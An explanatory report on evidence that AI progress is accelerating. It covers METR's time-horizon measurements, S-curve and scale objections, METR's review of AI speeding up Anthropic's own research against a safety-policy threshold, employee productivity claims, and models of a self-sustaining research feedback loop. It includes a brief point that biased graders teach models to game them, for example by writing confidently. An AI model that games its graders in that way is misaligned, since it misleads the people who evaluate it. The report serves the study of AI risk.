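The ECI and the maths index don't use the time humans take to complete tasks, and both began rising faster at about the same time as METR's horizons. An error in those human times could have exaggerated the acceleration in METR's data, but it could not have caused the acceleration in the other two.

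### Too few long tasks

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so few of them can show differences in ability among the newest models.

The effect on forecasts became obvious early in 2026. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra had added a little in case progress had sped up. Only weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, said the forecast already felt much too conservative, but Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally because there are so few very long tasks.

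One score is weak evidence of the rate of progress. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Anthropic released the model about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. If the true horizon was near the bottom of that interval, there had been no progress since Opus 4.5, but if it was near the top, horizons were doubling every three weeks. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

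The next table starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 and extends METR's three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Horizon passes 16 hours | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | about 1 October 2026 | about 22 hours |
| 131 days | mid-June 2026 | about 45 hours |
| 89 days | mid-April 2026 | about 120 hours |

The forecasts for the end of 2026 differ more than fivefold, but all exceed 16 hours, the level at which METR considers its existing tasks unreliable, so METR cannot use those tasks to determine which forecast was right.

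METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. This makes a fast pace more likely, because 16 hours is longer than even the fastest rate in the table would predict from Opus 4.5's estimated horizon. It doesn't rule out a slow pace, because Opus 4.5's true horizon could have been as long as 12 hours, the top of its interval. Starting from 12 hours, a model would have reached 16 hours by February even at the slowest rate.

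METR published an updated series on 20 November, with more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, although models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

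The exponential improvement in METR's update is steady, so the update supports continued fast progress among public models but gives no particular support to a second acceleration. The longer tasks let the test measure more capable models, but METR has estimated how long people would need for them, so the new horizons depend more on guesses about human times. Timing skilled people on these tasks would solve the problem, but it would be very expensive and take days or weeks per task.

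### An S-shaped curve

Some researchers read the same data as the first half of an S-curve, in which growth starts fast and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) divides AI capabilities into a part that comes from the base model and a part that comes from reasoning training. An S-curve fits METR's data far better than the other two kinds of curve the paper compares. The paper estimates that the base-model part began to slow just after the release of o1-preview, and it predicted that reasoning gains would soon begin to slow too, followed by a plateau.

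This analysis and Epoch AI's both credit reasoning training with the fast progress after 2024, but they differ about what comes next. Epoch AI's study could not settle that dispute because its analysts were testing for acceleration and did not look for a gradual slowdown. None of the smooth curves they considered could flatten; they could only steepen or, in some cases, become straight lines.

The trouble with the S-curve is that early data hardly constrain its ceiling. A simple version is

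H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where H is the horizon, K is the ceiling and m is the date at which H reaches half of K. Long before m, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(k(t − m)). Someone can multiply the ceiling by ten, move m later to compensate, and get practically the same curve for all the data so far. With a 131-day doubling time, a ceiling ten times as high delays the halfway date by only 435 days. Data that cannot distinguish between ceilings of 20 hours and 200 hours are a poor basis for predicting a plateau.

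*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* charts the S-curve beside METR's exponential, but acknowledges that the two fits are not directly comparable because they minimise different kinds of error.

An approaching plateau should at least give some warning. On an S-curve the proportional growth rate is

k × (1 − H/K),

so it has already fallen by half when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. A doubling time that began at 131 days would by then be 262 days, and METR's logarithmic chart would be bending visibly downwards. Nothing like that had appeared by November 2026. Horizons went from about 5 hours to at least 16 in the months around the paper's publication, the ECI kept rising at its post-2024 pace, and METR still found exponential improvement after adding longer tasks. The near-term plateau now looks unlikely. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible, and almost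 any real process must slow down eventually.

### Scales without natural units

A more difficult objection is that acceleration depends on the scale used to measure progress. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. A time horizon with a constant doubling time accelerates when plotted in hours, rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, and appears to slow down if the logarithm is taken again. The ECI has a similar weakness, because equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability only if test scores follow the curve that Epoch AI assumes.

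A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gradual curve, but not into a line with a sudden bend. The best evidence from 2024 looks like a sudden bend, so this version of the objection does not explain it. The sceptic needs a reason for the scale itself to change around the level that models reached in 2024.

Steady improvement could plausibly look like a speed-up if models moved in 2024 from tests made mostly of short tasks to tests made mostly of long ones. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, and its successor gets each step right 99% of the time. That improvement raises the success rate from 82% to 90% on tasks with ten steps, but from 13% to 37% on tasks with a hundred steps.

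This could affect both main measures. METR fits one curve to a suite that combines very short single-step tasks with longer software projects. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for the difference, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same basic S-shape. Many newer benchmarks also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning training improves most. The ECI could have given more weight to those skills just as companies began training for them.

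If so, the ECI and METR's horizons are less independent than they appear, and their agreement about 2024 may partly reflect a shared flaw. The maths index would not resolve this, because it also combines older, easier tests with newer, harder ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that does not combine tests in this way, is the measure that showed no acceleration. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, but Epoch AI's explanation about training fits the result equally well.

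A flaw in the index's scale may have exaggerated the acceleration of 2024, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. If the scale changed at a certain score, every company's models should have appeared to improve faster as they passed it. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Anthropic was not far behind in 2024, since its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, defines 130 on the index. Well before late 2025, its later models presumably passed the scores at which OpenAI's had sped up, yet Anthropic's progress did not speed up then.

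## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best public evidence on this question comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied the company's internal records. On 5 November they concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check part of the conclusion about the speed-up but very little of the conclusion about its cause.

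### What METR measured

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a small team that worked for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave the team most of the data it asked for. According to METR's report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, the computing power Anthropic used for training, headcounts, code output and staff surveys.

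In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic put its acceleration at 1.7x. METR got 1.9x because it added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models because it neither requested nor received access to them, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

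The 1.9x figure refers to growth in Anthropic's index, the AECI. Its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x.

That assumption matters because the index has to turn test scores into points. Under Epoch AI's S-shaped formula, going from 90% to 95% on a test counts for 1.8 times as much as going from 50% to 60%. If the difficulties followed a bell curve instead, it would count for 1.4 times as much. Progress near the top of a test can therefore look faster or slower depending on the curve, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1x, there would be almost no acceleration.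 Most of the team settled on about 2x after also weighing other evidence, but said that 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them.

Lorica notes that the ratio falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other developers' models. This could mean that Anthropic was slow before October 2025 and has partly been catching up. If the recent slope is the same in both calculations, including other companies' models makes the earlier slope 36% steeper. That fits nostalgebraist's observation that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic did not. Alternatively, Anthropic may really have sped up more than its competitors, and including their models dilutes the change. The comparison presumably also omits competitors' newest unreleased models.

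Both explanations could be partly right. The 1.9x figure is the relevant one for the change at Anthropic, while 1.4x is probably a better guide to how much faster the frontier as a whole is moving. Epoch AI's study of public models found no second speed-up.

Some of the 1.9x may also come from a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a smaller, lasting speed-up. Anthropic had calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above its earlier trend, worth about five months of progress, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above. If Mythos was already making research at Anthropic much faster, the effect is not visible in Opus 4.7's score.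 But models take months to build, so most of the benefit would have come in later models.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR had reasons to expect no speed-up. It explains in its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that research has diminishing returns and that progress depends on growing amounts of computing power. Anthropic could probably speed up markedly only if some other input had grown remarkably fast, so METR looked for one that had.

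It confidently ruled out training compute, the computing power used to make the models. Anthropic kept using more of it, but the growth did not speed up enough to explain the change. That left AI assistance, hiring, and better data or methods as the main possible explanations. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR could check this claim against the company's headcounts and records linking progress to particular employees, but the public cannot.

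Based partly on the timing, METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since then. By October 2026, its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on the share.

Attributing the acceleration to AI by ruling out other causes can overstate AI's role if one of those causes gets too little weight. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave too little weight to R&D compute, the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to run the tests. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%.

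The argument uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is R&D compute. Software progress here means better ways of building and training models, rather than training larger ones. Doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles software progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. By this calculation, extra labour provides a little under half of the gain from doubling both, and the rest depends on extra compute.

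Tadepalli infers the purchases from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than its records would be. But the company could certainly afford them. In the spring, Todd estimated that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. A company can speed up its spending on experiments without making its training runs grow faster, so METR's exclusion of training compute does not settle whether Anthropic did this.

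Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also a cause of the purchase, and METR's 80% figure could still be right. The distinction matters more for policy because, on Tadepalli's account, a government could remove much of the speed-up by restricting R&D compute, even if the models kept helping researchers as much as before.

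Even if 80% is right, it can mean slightly different things. Suppose Anthropic's progress runs at 2x. By addition, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 1x, so AI alone would give

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8x.

Causes of growth usually multiply, though. A team that is 10% larger and 50% more productive does 1.65 times as much work, rather than 1.6. By multiplication, AI alone gives

2^0.8 = 1.74x,

and everything else gives 2^0.2, or 1.15x. The two factors multiply to 2x. The table repeats the calculation for other overall speed-ups, and the last column uses a share of 50%, slightly above Tadepalli's estimate.

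| Overall speed-up | AI alone at 80%, by addition | AI alone at 80%, by multiplication | AI alone at 50%, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.23x | 1.14x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.31x | 1.18x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.67x | 1.38x |
| 2x | 1.80x | 1.74x | 1.41x |
| 3x | 2.60x | 2.41x | 1.73x |

The AI Futures Project's figure of about 1.7x is close to what METR's numbers imply, but it does not add independent support because Lifland and colleagues calculated it from METR's report. The choice between addition and multiplication hardly matters. The overall speed-up and AI's share matter far more, and METR is unsure about both.

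METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, automating more research tasks could speed up progress again, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. It says it may also have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, relying on an index of easily checked tasks, or comparing recent progress with a period in which Anthropic was unusually slow.

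Forgetting about hiring would inflate AI's share but leave the measured speed-up unchanged. A slow early period would inflate the speed-up itself. This doubt has the most outside support, given the drop to 1.4x with other companies' models. Further automation is mainly a reason to expect faster progress later.

Anthropic's redactions make this question hard to investigate further. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed material that included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can still redraw the AECI chart, as dprkay did, but they cannot see how METR weighed AI against the other causes. METR could say only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

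METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to models and free usage, according to an Associated Press story carried by NewsBreak. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress might appeal to investors. Anthropic could also have to admit, because of the same evidence, that it had passed a warning line in its own safety policy.

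### Anthropic's own estimates

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but not because of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and too few answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the company had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research while people were still doing part of it.

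By August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

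The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling as dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So METR did not think that crossing the threshold meant a catastrophe was close.

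Anthropic and METR can both be right, because "a factor of 2" can refer to two different comparisons. Anthropic's August statement compares its research with what it would achieve without AI. The policy compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If progress is twice that earlier pace and AI alone accounts for a 1.74x speedup, Anthropic has reached the policy's threshold even though AI has not doubled the speed of its research.

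Anthropic published two more estimates in the system cards for its next models. According to Mowshowitz, these were a speed-up of at least 1.5x for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, and about 1.7x for Haiku 5.5. Neither figure establishes a doubling, and METR's 1.9x falls just short of one. The threshold also depends on a sustained rate, which a few high estimates are not enough to show. But most of METR's interval for the ratio is close to 2 or above it, so Anthropic can hardly treat the threshold as distant.

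Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder who defended the redactions, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In the statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

### Why 12x productivity is not 12x progress

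Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji, they estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average in October. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because making individuals faster does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

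Some of the difference comes from what people have in mind when they vote. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of the job and does nothing for the other half. The whole job then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the old time, so the researcher is 1.85 times as fast overall. Even if AI helped that much with 80% of the job, the researcher would be 3.75 times as fast overall.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. In it, Greenblatt suggests a stricter test, asking whether Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if each employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much to the company. Someone who now writes code in minutes might sincerely report a fourfold gain without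 considering the two equally valuable.

The extra work is also less valuable on average. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Presumably they skipped the ideas they thought least promising. Testing those is useful, but ten times as many experiments will rarely produce ten times as many discoveries.

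Experiments then have to wait for computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour rose twelvefold and R&D compute stayed the same, software progress would run at 12^0.55, or 3.9, times its old speed. And software is only part of overall progress, because models also improve when companies train larger ones. If each contributed half of past progress, and AI sped up only the software half, overall progress would run at

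0.5 × 3.9 + 0.5 = 2.5x.

So even a genuine twelvefold increase in labour would make overall progress only about 2.5 times as fast. This is a rough calculation, because the formula and the equal split are both assumptions. By the same formula, researchers would have to be about five times as productive for AI alone to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is well below twelvefold but still a very large change in how people work.

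Under the same assumptions, a 1.6x gain in labour produces an overall speedup of about 1.15x. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the same figure for the effect of making engineering 1.6 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. If METR is right, the main surprise was how much labour the newest models add.

Code output gives another estimate of that labour. Anthropic called the eightfold rise in its engineers' code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) argues from this figure that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output by the second quarter of 2026. Others at METR disagree, and the condition is hard to meet because AI systems can easily write more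 lines than a task needs.

With the formula and equal split used above, doubling labour speeds up overall progress about 1.2 times, which happens to match the factor Lifland and colleagues assumed for May. For progress to reach their 1.7x by November, AI's contribution to labour would have had to grow about two and a half times in six months. Staff say their productivity doubled in a shorter period, so the polls are consistent with such rapid growth, but they are too unreliable to confirm it.

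Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027.

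However, a share of tasks doesn't directly measure how much faster the company works. If the 26% refers to working time and Claude needed no human time for its part, people would still have to do 74% of the old work, so the company would be at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. An effect of 1.7x would have to come largely from Claude's help with the work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. They also described early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training, and METR expects such work to matter more soon.

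OpenAI makes a similar claim. On 6 September, it said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it isn't evidence for or against OpenAI's claim.

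### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw from METR's assessment. Davidson now strongly believes the first, that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than those readers thought, but has changed position only moderately on the second, that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

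Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models do more research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort makes models more capable. With Greenblatt's formula, the loop can be written as a condition. Consider one step up in capability, such as five points on the ECI. Let m be the factor by which that step increases research labour, c the factor by which R&D compute grows in the meantime, and q the factor by which the next step needs more research than the last. The next step takes less time than the last if

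m^0.55 × c^0.45 > q.

Progress is steady if the two sides are equal and slows if q is larger. Davidson holds compute fixed by setting c to 1 to find out whether AI alone can sustain acceleration. The table shows how much labour would have to grow at each step to keep the pace from falling.

| Extra research the next step needs | Labour growth needed with fixed compute | Labour growth needed if compute doubles |
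|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.1x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 3.5x | 2x |
| 3x | 7.4x | 4.2x |

METR's report has led Davidson to think that AI's research labour grows much faster with capability than it previously seemed to, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in useful research work. The return on research effort also looks a little higher, since reinforcement learning, for example, made progress easier without AI doing any of the research. The less of the recent speed-up someone attributes to AI's labour, the more they have to explain in some other way, perhaps by concluding that each unit of research now yields more.

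Compute is harder to assess. Economists who expect a strong bottleneck think that more labour achieves little without more compute, and vice versa. In the extreme case, twice as many researchers would achieve no more than half as many if they had to share the same number of experiments. Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out strong versions of this view, because labour sped up but compute growth did not.

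That inference is weak if Tadepalli is right. If Anthropic greatly increased its R&D compute along with its researchers' output, we can learn little from the doubling about what labour could achieve without more compute. Even an economist who expected a severe bottleneck would have predicted faster progress if both inputs grew. METR's finding does not solve this problem, because it concerns training compute and the inference depends on the compute used to run experiments. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how fast its R&D compute has grown, but it considers that kind of detail a roadmap for competitors.

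METR looked for bottlenecks directly and saw no evidence that data, computing power for training or experiments, or a lack of better methods would create a significant one in the next 12 months. If that is right, Anthropic's progress could speed up further. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its current assessment. Unlike Davidson, METR also did not assume that computing power stays fixed. A company that keeps buying chips may avoid a bottleneck that would stop it if the purchases ended.

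Researchers can discover some improvements only at a larger scale. Davidson considers it possible that much progress depends on methods whose benefits appear only in training runs bigger than any before. If so, AI systems that generated and tested ideas in small experiments would miss these methods, and even a very large automated workforce would have to wait for bigger runs.

Davidson is less convinced of accelerating progress than the AI Futures Project is, and concludes that the evidence favours it but is far from overwhelming. Even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and thinks society could not cope with that pace.

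## Do gains on tests carry over to open-ended work?

METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that is easy to check. Much of a researcher's work has neither, such as deciding which question is worth a month of computing power, whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and when to abandon an idea. Models are improving at this kind of work too, but they are further behind, and researchers have only begun to measure how quickly the models are catching up.

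### Why training favours checkable work

Reinforcement learning depends on grading every attempt, and a program can grade code in seconds. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A grade for a research direction may take months to arrive, and experts may still disagree about it.

Unreliable grades slow learning down more than one might expect. Suppose one way of working succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, and a grader judges each attempt correctly with probability a. The difference in average grades is then

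10 × (2a − 1) points.

With a perfect grader the difference is the full 10 points, but with a grader who is right 60% of the time it is only 2. The number of attempts needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the model needs roughly 25 times as many attempts to detect the smaller difference. More attempts do not help if the grader's errors consistently favor one kind of answer. For example, if graders prefer confident writing, training will teach the model to write confidently.

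People who build tests face the same constraint. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring makes its tasks less open-ended and leaves less room for value judgements, and that few require careful use of a limited resource. Companies therefore train models on much the same kind of work that benchmarks contain, so scores can rise faster than ability at other kinds of work.

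The choice of tasks adds another bias. In its January note on limitations, METR explains that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. Models will usually master these tasks sooner than ordinary work. If developers choose tasks the same way every year, progress looks faster than it is, but it does not look as if it is accelerating. The spread of reinforcement learning in 2024 could create that appearance, because it may have widened the gap between models' performance on checkable work and on other work just as the main indexes steepened.

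Some skill carries over. A model that has learned to find bugs in code will probably be better at spotting mistakes in an experiment. But the transfer can be very incomplete. The same METR note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours on METR's original software tasks. Coffee-making is an extreme case because it is physical. Research judgement is closer to what the models practise, but it is unclear how much closer.

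### METR's judgement tasks

In a METR update published on 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues tried to test judgement directly. According to Newsroom America, the update included tasks that depend on judgement and would matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who design such evaluations themselves, scored the designs. The designer has to think of an ability worth measuring and a task that isolates it, and has to foresee how a model could pass without having the ability. METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

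In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may matter beyond philosophy, because a model that could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones could generate a hundred research ideas and keep the best. It could also grade other models' attempts at open-ended work, giving companies the cheap, fast grades that reinforcement learning lacks for such work. Models that judge less well than people are poorer substitutes for them in both roles.

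Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than usefulness to METR's staff, since no design reached that. The ratings can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement, because nobody can say how far apart they are.

The count of useful designs is also a poor guide to the pace of progress. Designs could improve from hopeless to nearly good while the count stayed at zero, and then one more modest improvement could raise it quickly. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

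### OpenAI's records of real research tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what agents do in everyday research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September post of the same name, groups research tasks by how long OpenAI estimates a person would need. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

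Agents' success rates varied widely by the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

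This ranking does not follow from the theory about checkable work. Agents did worst at serving code, which ought to be among the easier things to check because it either runs or fails, and they did well at communication, which has no answer key. The mix of task lengths may differ between categories, and readers may accept a passable memo more readily than engineers accept passable code. Still, real work is plainly hard for an AI model for reasons beyond whether a program can check the result. Large private codebases and unwritten habits probably matter as well.

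TechRadar also reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement, planning experiments and producing reliable results. They often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix.

### Comparing OpenAI's records with METR's tests

Naam compares these records with time horizons that are estimated from benchmark scores, not measured in tests. Naam converts a model's ECI score into an 80% time horizon by assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. For OpenAI, this gives about nine hours, 33 times the 16 minutes that Naam derives from the company's records. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the 16 minutes. So about half of the factor of 33 comes from extending the chart to newer models by a rule of thumb.

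The two sources also differ in most of the ways that affect a horizon.

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Written for testing, with automatic scoring | Research work from inside the company |
| Human time | Timings of paid professionals, or estimates | Estimates |
| Human help | None | None, for a task to count as autonomous |
| Model | One named model for each horizon | The agents in use in a given month |
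| Published result | Length of task at 50% and 80% success | Success rate for each band of task length |

Different assumptions about human speed may account for the largest part of the gap. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, OpenAI might record one hour for a task that METR would count as ten. A tenfold difference in speed would reduce a gap of 33 to about three, close to the two or three that Redwood Research estimated. A threefold difference would leave a gap of 11.

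Unclear or impossible tasks also lower the results at OpenAI. If 10% of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible, agents have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, agents have to succeed on all the rest, so the 80% horizon is close to zero however capable they are. METR removes unclear or impossible tasks from its tests when it finds them. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment hardly affects the conclusions.

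METR's models work alone, and OpenAI's rates, as TechRadar describes them, also count only the tasks that agents complete without human intervention. In real work, researchers can step in. An agent that needs one correction halfway through a six-hour task has presumably failed by this measure, although it may have saved its user most of a day.

The choice of success rate matters even more because it changes how fast progress appears to be. The calculation below uses METR's formula to convert OpenAI's published success rates into approximate horizons. It places each band of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, and draws METR's curve through the two points.

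| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | about 19 months |

At 80% success, the time horizon on real work at OpenAI has barely grown, which supports Naam's claim that real work is falling far behind the forecasts. At 50%, the horizon has been doubling almost as fast as on METR's tests. The curve of success against task length became flatter over the seven months because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. Which success rate matters depends on the use. A researcher who can quickly tell whether an experiment worked can use an agent that fails half the time, while someone who wants to leave agents unsupervised needs a success rate far above 80%.

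The 50% figures are more reliable than the 80% figures. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range of tasks they describe. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes rather than 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. The growth is also clear without a fitted curve. October's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than March's agents did on tasks half as long, so the horizon at those success rates more than doubled within seven months.

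OpenAI's version of the capabilities index allows a fairer comparison than METR's chart because both sets of figures come from the same company. Under Naam's rule, the index's rise of 16.4 points a year should have multiplied time horizons by about 3.8 over the seven months. On real tasks, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.3. Naam is therefore right that the gap is widening, but at 50% success it widened by only about 40%.

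### From completed tasks to finished research

An agent could complete every task on a list and still produce poor research, because research also requires deciding which tasks are worth doing. METR tested that skill using the NanoGPT speedrun, which falls between a benchmark and open research. In the speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Anyone can check an entry by timing it, but nobody prescribes how to make the training faster. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

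The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR compared people with AI on this problem. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026.

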